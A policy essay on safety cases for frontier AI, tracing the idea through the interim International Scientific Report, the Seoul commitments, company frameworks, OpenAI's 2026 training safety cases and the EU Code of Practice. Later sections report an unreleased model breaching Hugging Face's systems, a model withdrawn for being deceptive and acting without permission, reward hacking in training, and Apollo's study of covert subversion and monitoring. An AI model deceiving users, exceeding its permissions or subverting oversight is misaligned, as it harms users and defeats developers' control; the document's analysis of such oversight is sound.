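They expect developers to move down this list as models improve. They rate tests of dangerous capabilities, the usual basis for an inability argument, highly on practicality and strength but "weak" on scalability, meaning that the argument would probably fail for systems able to automate half of all cognitive work in a major economy. Arguments from trustworthiness will probably need fundamental research advances. None of the 16 specific arguments they rate gets full marks on all three scales.

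If progress is rapid, a developer could therefore have a model too capable for an inability argument before any other kind of argument is ready. The scheme would still protect the public if the developer stopped or the regulator refused. But the interim report lists competitive pressure to release products quickly among its risk factors, so it would be unwise to rely on the developer stopping.

Rapid progress also uses up a safety margin sooner. According to the interim report, the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold per year, and algorithms were becoming 1.5 to 3 times as efficient each year. Together, these trends multiply effective compute, the measure Anthropic used in its 2023 policy, by 6 to 12 each year. Suppose a developer shows that its current model could have four times as much effective compute before becoming dangerous. At those rates, a successor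 would use up the margin in about seven to nine months. If effective compute only doubled each year, the margin would last two years. A regulator who took six months to review each case would have ample time at the slower rate, but at the faster rates would approve a case shortly before the next model needed a new argument.

A safety case can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Clymer and colleagues note that users have often found new ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release, for example by prompting it to "think step-by-step". They therefore want developers to show a wide margin of safety, or to monitor how people use the model and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, which is possible only if the developer has kept the weights secure.

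The word "often" also matters in the claim that less capable models "often pose less risk", because many harms in the interim report come from models that work badly, such as those that give unsuitable medical advice or are biased against some job applicants. A less capable model could easily be worse in both respects. The argument about pace works for misuse and loss of control, but much less well for malfunctions.

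### The reviewer and the risk case

The interim International Scientific Report says safety cases are attractive partly because the developer, who knows the product best, does most of the work. It adds that the regulator "or a suitable third party" must have the technical expertise to evaluate the safety case.

Developers and reviewers would both be in a weaker position with AI than with an aircraft. The interim report's executive summary states that most of the inner workings of these models are inscrutable, even to their developers. A developer knows how it trained a model and how the model did on tests, but it can't trace a failure through the model's parts as an engineer can with a pump. The report describes several governments as beginning to build the capacity to test and audit models, and notes that companies often refused independent auditors the access they needed. The UK had put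 an initial £100 million into its AI Safety Institute, according to the UK Government.

In the last two sentences of the paragraph, the interim report warns that safety cases often cover only some of the risks and miss important ones. It cites reference 690, Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, and reference 691, a 2011 article by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The article is about learning from accidents, and its title doesn't mention safety cases. Clymer and colleagues make the same criticism but cite a different 2011 work by Leveson, a white paper on the use of safety cases in certification. The interim report may have cited the wrong one.

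They turn again to Clymer and colleagues for a remedy. A team of outside experts writes a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and the reviewer reads it alongside the safety case. The name comes from Haddon-Cave, who proposed turning safety cases into risk cases so that reviewers would concentrate on potential failures. Clymer and colleagues keep both documents to put the AI system "on trial", and suggest several rounds of replies and in-person discussion, as in the FDA's advisory committees. They also want regulators to fund the outside experts, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

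The company whose testers failed in all 600 attempts to get help with invoice fraud from its chatbot might write a safety case that is careful about statistics but never mentions that every attempt was in English. Someone writing a risk case could point out that some chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data, a finding that the interim report cites. The calculation from the 600 attempts would still be correct, but it would no longer support the claim about users in general. A reviewer who had only the company's safety case would have to notice this problem without help.

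Risk cases have limits too. Outside experts need access to the model, and the interim report describes how often companies refuse it. These experts may also share the company's blind spots, especially if they come from the same small field.

Clymer and colleagues made five recommendations to institutions using safety cases, and the interim report included only the one about risk cases. One of the four it left out was that auditors should keep checking whether a case still holds, and that certification should end if it doesn't. That recommendation would have helped deal with rapid progress, which makes a sound case more likely to stop being sound.

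### How much weight did the writers give the idea?

The interim report's paragraph on safety cases is longer than the nearby passages on layered defences and companies' thresholds, but its contents don't appear in any of the parts a busy reader would look at.

| Idea | Main passage in section 5.1 | Key-information box for section 5.1 | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | About 180 words | No | No |
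| Layered defences | About 115 words | Yes, as "a practical strategy" | No |
| Companies' capability thresholds | About 90 words | No | No |
| Weakness of current methods for measuring risk | Several passages | Yes | Yes |

The executive summary covers training, monitoring, bias and privacy, but omits safety cases along with nearly everything else in the section on risk management. The omission therefore doesn't show that the writers valued safety cases less than their other ideas about managing risk. The key-information box is better evidence of their priorities. Only one of its four points gives practical engineering advice, which is to layer several safeguards because no single method can guarantee safety.

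The interim International Scientific Report says that layers of defence should be independent, and a developer could use a safety case to show that they are. Suppose three filters each stop 90% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, one request in a thousand gets past all three. If the same requests get past every filter, one in ten does. As with thresholds, the report presents layered defences and safety cases side by side but does not connect them.

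The glossary has entries for model cards, red teaming and evaluations but none for safety cases. In his closing note, Bengio lists topics he wanted the next edition to cover in more detail, such as the environment and unequal access to AI, but not safety cases. He also wanted the next edition to be more explicit about how compelling particular pieces of research were. Such an assessment would have helped in the safety case paragraph, which relies twice on a paper by Clymer and colleagues that was ten weeks old. One of the report's criteria for a high-quality source was influence in the scientific community, which is hard to establish in ten weeks.

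The interim report also records dissenting views from one member of the expert panel, which had seen a near-final draft. Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland found the tone too negative and asked for future editions to cover human rights assessments carried out before an AI system is developed or deployed. No panel member recorded an objection to safety cases, probably because the paragraph on them made no recommendation and so gave the panel little to object to.

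### The later reports

On 29 January 2025, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) published the full version, *International AI Safety Report*, in time for the Paris summit. The group of experts had grown to 100, and industry and civil society could now comment on the text. According to the UK Government's landing page for *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the report makes no policy recommendations, so like the interim version it could describe safety cases without recommending them.

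In November 2025 the UK government published an update on technical safeguards and risk management, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Its reference list includes at least seven works on safety cases for AI. One is the paper by Clymer and colleagues, the only one the interim report had cited in its paragraph on safety cases. The other six came out after the interim report.

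Several of the newer works attempt at least part of a safety case, and they roughly follow the order that Clymer and colleagues had predicted. One is a template for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, another is an example of a case for safeguards against misuse, and a third sketches an argument that a model is aligned with its developers' intentions. John McDermid of the University of York, a senior adviser on the interim report, co-wrote a fourth, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. The reference list shows that the update's writers knew this literature, but not how far they relied on it.

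The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026 with a narrower scope, "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The interim report had covered everything from biological weapons to copyright, jobs and carbon emissions, and no developer could write one manageable argument that a chatbot is safe enough in all those respects. Clymer and colleagues had already narrowed the task. Under their definition, a developer has to show only that the probability of a catastrophe is below a set level, such as 0.1%, for as long as the system is in use.

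## How close did the Seoul commitments come to requiring a safety case?

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit and four days after the interim report came out, the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by 16 of the companies that could write safety cases. The signatories included the large American developers, Samsung, the French start-up Mistral AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

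The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks one risks little more than embarrassment. They don't contain the phrase "safety case" or the word "justify", which the UK government had used about training runs in its October paper. On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the UK and Republic of Korea governments added more organisations to the list. METR counts four companies that joined after the original 16.

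### The eight paragraphs

The companies each agreed to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly. To "demonstrate" that they had done so, each would publish a framework for handling severe risks before the summit in France. The commitments give the details in eight numbered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What each company promised | Nearest part of a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Evidence and context of use |
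| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, and check whether a model has crossed one | The standard for "safe enough" |
| III | To set out how it will choose and apply safeguards | Part of the evidence |
| IV | To continue with a model that reaches a threshold only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below that threshold | The safety claim |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | None |
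| VI | To keep to paragraphs I to V, with assigned roles and enough resources | Perhaps an internal reviewer |
| VII | To be open about how it carries out I to VI, and to share further detail with trusted actors | Perhaps an outside reader |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in all this, "if at all" | Perhaps an outside reviewer |

Under Paragraph I, the company has to consider what each model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable use and misuse. An engineer would want the same information for a safety case. But the company doesn't have to publish the assessment or even write it up as a single document, and it has to consider outside testers' results only "as appropriate".

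The only explanation of a safety judgment that the companies promised is in paragraph II. A company has to explain how it decided on its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. It may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or where people use the model. If the threshold is that a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, for example, learning that a model falls short of it is reassuring only if the threshold is in the right place, and readers need the company's reasons to judge that. But the company gives these reasons once, for all its models, and they don't show whether a particular model falls short of the threshold.

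The thresholds also leave a gap, because Paragraph II is about the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and a risk below that level isn't necessarily acceptable. The Seoul commitments have no equivalent of the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, which the UK government had offered companies as an option in October. A company could go ahead with five separate risks that were each just below a threshold of one in ten thousand per year, even though together they would come to about one in two thousand.

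### "Only if they assess"

Paragraph IV comes closest to requiring a safety case. Once a model's risks reach a threshold, companies may develop or deploy it further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". They promise not to develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds.

A company that goes ahead under this paragraph has in effect claimed that a particular model is safe enough by the company's own standard. This satisfies the first item of the five-feature test, although the company doesn't have to state the claim publicly. The company also needs evidence to make the assessment, which mostly satisfies the third item.

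The Seoul commitments put the burden of proof on the developer only after a model has crossed a threshold, when the company needs a positive finding that the residual risk is low enough. Before then, the company has to assess whether the model has crossed the threshold, but if its testers can't tell, it could conclude that it has found no sign that the model has and carry on. If a safety case were required, the company couldn't release the model while that doubt remained. The tests for crossing a threshold are often the least reliable part of the process, so this is probably the wrong place to be lenient.

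The other two items are missing. No paragraph commits a company to explaining in writing why the evidence about one model supports the conclusion, and the word "they" in paragraph IV means that each company judges its own claim. A company could give its head of safety a veto under paragraph VI, or invite a panel of outsiders and describe it under paragraph VIII, but it could also comply with paragraph VIII by reporting that no outsider takes part.

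Bengio's interim report had assumed that a regulator or third party would check safety cases. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), he welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that a voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". In the same release, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. That seems right, but the public would learn much less about whether a newly released model was safe.

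Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to "demonstrate" their good conduct by publishing a policy, possibly a year or more before training the models it will apply to. In engineering, the word usually means showing that a system meets a standard.

### Does paragraph VII leave room for one?

Paragraph VII is the best place to start looking for a safety case in the commitments. In it, the companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. Under the same paragraph, they should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments.

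To carry out paragraph IV, a company has to reach a judgment about a particular model. The details behind that judgment therefore fall under paragraph VII, so a government could reasonably ask to see them. If the company replied with its full reasoning, it would be giving the government something very close to a safety case.

The reading is fair, but a company could also respond with only test results, because paragraph VII covers "information", which doesn't have to include reasoning. The company shares this information "as appropriate", which leaves most of the decision to the company. On the five-feature test, the trusted actor who receives the information might count as a reader, but has no duty to evaluate it and no power to object.

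There is also a practical problem with who would receive the detailed information. The commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Of the original 16 companies, nine were based in the US, two each in the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, and one each in Canada, France and China. None had its headquarters in the UK, since London-based Google DeepMind belongs to Google. The UK government had led the work on the commitments and already had an AI Safety Institute, but it would have had to count as one of the other trusted actors to receive the information.

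### The chatbot and the fraudster under the commitments

The invented company whose chatbot might help criminals with invoice fraud could first ask whether the commitments cover fraud at all. They concern severe risks, and the examples governments gave at Seoul were chemical and biological weapons and AI that evades human control. The company could leave fraud out of its framework and still meet every commitment.

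Suppose the developer includes fraud anyway. It publishes a threshold under which the chatbot may give usable help in no more than 1% of users' attempts to get it. It explains why it chose 1%, describes its filters, and sets out what it will do if the chatbot exceeds the threshold. It also commits to making 300 adversarial attempts before each release, and to going ahead only if they all fail. The number 300 is sensible because, if the true success rate were 1% and the attempts were independent, all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

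The company runs the test, sees no successes and releases the chatbot. It has done everything it promised without having to tell anyone outside the company how varied the 300 attempts were or how well they were scored.

A safety case would have to cover those points and also a weakness in the rule itself. If the chatbot fails the test, the company can adjust the filters and retest until it passes. Even if the adjustments do nothing and the true rate stays at 1%, the chatbot has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten rounds. The passing round will show 0 successes in 300 attempts, and the company can truthfully report that the chatbot met the threshold in its framework. A reviewer of the safety case would ask why that round should count for more than the earlier ones.

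The commitments do help with the choice of 1% itself, because the company has to explain it under paragraph II. Victims of fraud, banks and rival companies can then read the explanation and disagree with it.

### What changed after October 2023

The Seoul companies promised to do what the October paper had only suggested, which made the commitments stronger for finished models. Criteria for accepting residual risk were optional in October, but in May the companies promised to stop if the risk was too high.

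The commitments are weaker before training. None of the eight paragraphs directly matches the justification for a training run that the UK government had wanted. A company assesses risks before training "as appropriate" and doesn't have to give the result to anyone unless paragraph VII covers it. Paragraph IV applies to development as well as deployment, but its test begins only when a model's risks reach a threshold, so it does little about a training run that turns out to be dangerous halfway through, after the company had judged the risks to be below that threshold.

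Neither text therefore includes both the explanation of a particular decision that the October paper called for and the duty to stop that the Seoul companies accepted.

### What the governments promised one another

None of the three texts that governments signed at Seoul uses the phrase "safety case". The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints all three.

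In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU recognise the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. They also "note" the companies' commitments. Diplomats use that word when they don't want to endorse something or add to it. The rest of the declaration is mostly about cooperation between countries and sets out no actions for developers.

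The same leaders agreed an annex on research, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They wanted evidence "to inform policy efforts", so it would be about AI in general rather than a particular system, although a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence" sounds like the foundation of a safety case. They also intended to share or jointly create evaluations and to promote international standards. Both would make safety cases easier to write and compare, because a reviewer could trust a test that several countries had checked.

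The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed the next day, comes closer to requiring a safety case. It lists criteria for assessing the risk of a frontier model, such as its capabilities and propensities, its safeguards and their robustness against attack, foreseeable uses and misuses, and the wider system around the model. A good safety case would cover all of these. The ministers also accepted a role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" and reaffirmed developers' particular responsibility for the safety of their systems, which is perhaps loosely related to the burden of proof. However, the criteria are for whoever assesses the risk, and the statement does not require developers to make a case to anyone.

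The ministers' plan for thresholds could have mattered more. They intended to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), Donelan said companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would collaborate to set thresholds "where risks become severe".

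A threshold agreed by governments would have given companies a standard that they hadn't written themselves, like the regulator's limit assumed in the interim report. But governments would have set only one of Donelan's two kinds of threshold, the one marking where a model needs safeguards. Companies would still have decided when to refuse a release, so a company could have judged its own safeguards good enough even if ministers had agreed on every number.

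### What the companies' frameworks contain

The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. In December 2025, METR's list of companies with frontier safety policies had twelve names, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, were missing, although METR may define a frontier safety policy more strictly than some of them would.

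METR also recorded which elements each framework contained, which gives a rough check on paragraph IV. Nine of the ten signatories on the list, all but Cohere, had conditions for halting deployment. Only six had conditions for halting development, though all ten had promised both.

Most frameworks state their aims in terms that a safety case would have to justify. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force at the end of 2025 described its required safeguards as "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels". The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also in force then, rules out deploying a model with "High" capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Somebody inside the company has to decide what is "acceptable" or "sufficiently minimized" for each model, and the quality of the framework depends largely on whether that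 person has to write down the reasons and show them to anyone.

Google DeepMind adopted the term "safety case" itself. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels needs a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. This requirement has all five features if an internal reviewer counts. It applies only to models that have reached a critical level, so the company doesn't need a safety case to support its judgment that a model has not reached one.

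On a 2024 page also labelled *Safety Cases*, but separate from the paper by Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers outlined the structure of possible safety arguments for more capable models. They called these outlines sketches. A full safety case would add quantitative assessments, protocols for safeguards and experimental designs, and "could easily be hundreds of pages long". Ideally, it would conclude with a limit on the probability of a catastrophe from training or deploying the system. Writing a full safety case for each model would take a company far more work than its framework did.

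Legislators have mostly built on frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers its thresholds for catastrophic risk. This turned the companies' voluntary promise at Seoul into a legal duty in the state where many of them are based. In May 2026, OpenAI responded to this law and to EU rules with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, to models it uses internally. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

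In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in that document, which largely dated from 2023.

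### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

The most detailed plan since then is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026. It covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. This stage can itself be risky, because a model may find harmful ways to earn the reward and have the tools to carry them out.

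OpenAI's document is worded more cautiously than its title. The company believes "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. "Ideally", this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

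*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how the review works. The documentation covers training the model to behave as intended, containing it in isolated computer environments ("sandboxes"), and monitoring it while it runs. When the documentation is ready, a different member of staff writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and assessing the risk independently. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the documentation, and any one of them can veto the run.

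Under OpenAI's plan, even an approved run pauses automatically if the staff on call don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected runs. Clymer and colleagues had recommended something similar for certification.

The dissent report is close to their idea of a risk case, except that its writer is a colleague of the people whose work is being challenged instead of an outside expert. A colleague will know the system better and may find faults that an outsider would miss. But the company pays the colleague, who may also have a friend on the training team, so it would help if some dissent reports came from elsewhere. OpenAI did plan to open the documentation to internal oversight bodies and to give auditors enough access to check it.

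On paper, these guidelines include all five features of the test: a claim about one training run, an argument, evidence, a burden of proof on the team that wants to continue, and reviewers who can refuse. They resemble the UK's request for a justification before training, except that OpenAI's main reviewers are its own leaders instead of officials. Like that request, the guidelines stop at training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

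The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that carrying out everything on the list would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was, but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about OpenAI's habit of enumerating risks, presumably because a danger that nobody has listed gets no safeguard. He also wanted more people to have a veto, including the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power did not sit at one level of management.

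The worry about lists is justified, because documentation could show that the company had reviewed its data, tested its sandboxes and answered its alerts, and still leave its leaders to judge whether the run was safe enough. Whether the documents contain an argument or only a completed checklist will depend on how demanding those leaders and the dissenters are, which outsiders can't easily observe.

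There is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders will refuse to release a model. In the same week as the post, the company dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would push ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. This was a release decision based on tests, so it doesn't show how the reviewers of a safety case would behave, but it does show that they would be working in a company that sometimes decides against releasing a model.

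Safety cases had moved from aspiration to practice by 18 November, according to OpenAI. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the "new processes" the company had introduced, and says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to public release. Under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves open how often it does so.

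Outsiders entered the process that same week. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations, among them METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, "complementing our safety cases". Apollo is to spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims:

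- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

These could serve as the sub-claims of a safety case, and an outside body will test them. If the first two failed, OpenAI would have to rely much more heavily on the fourth.

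Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's power lies in what it can publish, which is also limited. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't use what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that.

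## Did other official texts of 2023 and 2024 use the idea?

In most other official texts on frontier AI from 2023 and 2024, governments asked companies to test their models and share the results, which provides evidence but no argument that the models are safe. The main exception is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its final text doesn't use the phrase "safety case", but companies that sign it promise to explain in detail why each model's risks are acceptable.

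### Bletchley: responsibility, tests and one sentence about proof

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 left three main texts, and neither "safety case" nor "assurance case" occurs in any of them.

The best known of these texts is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a joint declaration by 28 countries and the EU, published by the UK government. It affirms that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems. That is weaker than a burden of proof, because a developer can have this responsibility without having to prove beforehand that its system is safe. The declaration also encourages companies to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, but such plans belong in a safety framework rather than a safety case.

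The roundtable chairs went further in their notes on the summit's first day, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the session on science. According to her summary, the burden of proof on safety "should remain with the vendors of AI", and the role of scientists is to design tests that demonstrate safety for policymakers. The summary also notes that the field has a lot to learn from safety engineering.

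This gives the developer a burden of proof, some evidence and an audience, but no argument, because the tests are supposed to demonstrate safety by themselves. The division of labour is also a little odd. If outside scientists design the tests, a developer that passes has met somebody else's standard and has no particular reason to mention a danger that the tests overlook. Nuclear operators can't leave out a danger on those grounds, because they are responsible for their own safety cases. The word "remain" also overstates developers' existing duties, since in most countries in 2023 no law made a company show that a general-purpose model was safe before releasing it.

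The notes also have little authority. The UK published them as chair of the summit and stated that they were not a government policy document. Another session, chaired by the Technology Secretary, concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and could not replace government standards and regulation. Licensing was a topic for the session on national policy. A licensing authority would have been a reviewer that could refuse a licence, but the chair's summary mentions product safety laws and regulatory sandboxes, and not licences.

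On the second day a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies agreed to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China had signed the declaration but was not in this group. Developers were to design and run safety tests, and governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders also tested the models, before and after deployment. The participants did not agree on what result would count as a pass or who would decide.

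The arrangement could even have weakened the burden on developers. If a government laboratory tested a model and found nothing alarming, the company could cite the result without anyone explaining why it was reassuring enough. The UK government seems to have seen this danger. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), which set out the plans for AISI, it ruled out using the Institute's evaluations to declare a system safe, because it doubted that the available techniques could support that verdict. It also said that the Institute was not a regulator. AISI's three functions were testing, research and the exchange of information, so its job at its founding did not include judging a developer's argument. It took an interest in safety cases only later.

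### The UK's own plans for regulation

The UK government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit. It set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors. The first is that AI systems should be safe, secure and robust, and that their risks should be continually identified and managed. The government did not initially put the principles into law.

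Whether a company has to write a safety case under this scheme depends on the sector. ONR already expects one from a company that wants to put an AI-controlled robot in a nuclear plant, but there is no equivalent regulator for general-purpose chatbots. The white paper discusses "assurance" at length, meaning techniques such as audits and impact assessments. These could supply evidence for an assurance case but don't amount to one.

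In February 2024 the government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. By then it was considering frontier models specifically, and it expected that every country would eventually need legislation. But it wanted to understand the risks better before legislating, and it would consider binding measures if existing measures proved inadequate and it had found well-targeted replacements.

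This places the burden of proof on regulation, because the government had to be convinced that a rule was needed before developers had to justify their models. The position is respectable, since a premature rule can do harm and is hard to withdraw. But the companies held much of the information about the risks, and requiring them to justify each model is one way to get it.

### The United States and the G7: send in the results

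In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. The UK's October paper later built on the same list. The document opens by stating that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before introducing them to the public, which resembles the top-level claim of a safety case. It then describes that duty as testing the systems, letting outsiders test them, and publishing the results. Companies promised reports on significant new models, including the adversarial testing used to evaluate each model's fitness for deployment, but they did not promise to explain why the results showed that a model was fit to deploy.

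President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, made part of this mandatory. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, it directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, red-teaming results, and the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives.

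The last item is the closest to an argument, but it is still a description. The order set no scores that a model had to reach and gave officials no procedure for objecting to a release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

On the same day as the order, the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which came out of talks that Japan had started in Hiroshima. Its eleven actions include identifying, evaluating and mitigating risks throughout a system's life, and publishing reports on the system's capabilities, its limitations and the results of red teaming done to judge whether it was fit to leave development. The code resembles the White House text so closely that the G7 presumably started from it, and like that text, it does not ask developers for a safety case.

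In July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance organised around seven objectives. It recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for it, measure the risk, and make sure they have managed it before deployment. A company that did all this would have reached a judgment about one model, which the executive order did not require. However, the draft covers only misuse, not accidents or loss of control.

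### The EU AI Act: arguing for an exemption

The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, is the only general statute among these texts. It places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those with frontier capabilities and enough reach to harm a whole society. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the models secure. It does not require them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

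Article 52 of the Act contains a limited duty of this kind. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider may respond with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The European Commission must reject the arguments if it finds them unconvincing.

This formally passes the five-feature test, since the Commission can refuse. It resembles the inability argument that engineers expect developers to use for weak models. But the stakes are low, because a provider that loses may still sell the model and only has to accept the duties of Article 55. A provider whose model is obviously at the frontier has no reason to try. The Act therefore gets an explicit safety argument only from companies that think their models are too weak to warrant those duties.

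### How the Code of Practice filled the gap

The Act left the details of Article 55 to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote over nine months. Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the interim International Scientific Report, chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation. Daniel Privitera, who had led the report's writing group, was one of his vice-chairs.

The European Commission published the first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 14 November 2024, according to its *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Under the draft, a company would write a Safety and Security Report on each model with systemic risk. The report would set out risk assessment results, mitigations and the conditions for going ahead, and would form the basis of any decision to develop or deploy the model, according to the law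 firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*.

Five weeks later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the engineering definition of a safety case than any other official text of the period. Under Measure 5.3, the report on a model must contain a "clear chain of reasoning" between its evidence and the safety claims that the company uses to justify deployment, and must state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. This wording covers the claims, argument and evidence of a safety case without using the term.

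In the same revision, the drafters dropped the first draft's requirement that the report match the document the company used internally for its decision. Some respondents had called this onerous and warned that it would backfire, for example because legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. Oliver and colleagues accepted the criticism and required only the reasoning used to justify the decision.

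The objection is plausible, since people write less frankly when they expect a regulator to read their work. But separating the document for the regulator from the document for the decision lets a company decide first and have someone write the reasons afterwards. A safety case is supposed to make its writers look for problems while they can still act on them, and people justifying a decision already made mostly look for good wording instead.

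The drafters had also attached numerical performance indicators to many measures, such as a target that reports compare 100% of identified risks with and without safeguards. Measure 5.3 had none, probably because the quality of an argument is hard to express as a percentage. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the indicators and sharpened the reporting commitments.

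### What the final Code requires

The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), came out on 10 July 2025. It doesn't use the terms "safety case" or "assurance case", and it no longer uses "chain of reasoning". Under Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", a company's report on a model has to give a "detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The report also has to list the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

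The Code therefore requires a reasoned justification for each model. It is less explicit than the second draft about the argument but more explicit about the claim. A company can no longer choose which safety claim to defend and must defend the claim that the risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to judge each risk separately and then the overall risk, which addresses the problem of combined risks that the Seoul commitments left open.

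Measure 4.1 also requires the other half of the reasoning. A company must define measurable tiers of risk in its framework and justify how using them ensures that the risks are acceptable. The company thus explains in its framework why it set the limit of acceptable risk where it did, and in its report why a particular model stays within that limit. Researchers at AISI have described a safety case for a frontier model in nearly the same two parts.

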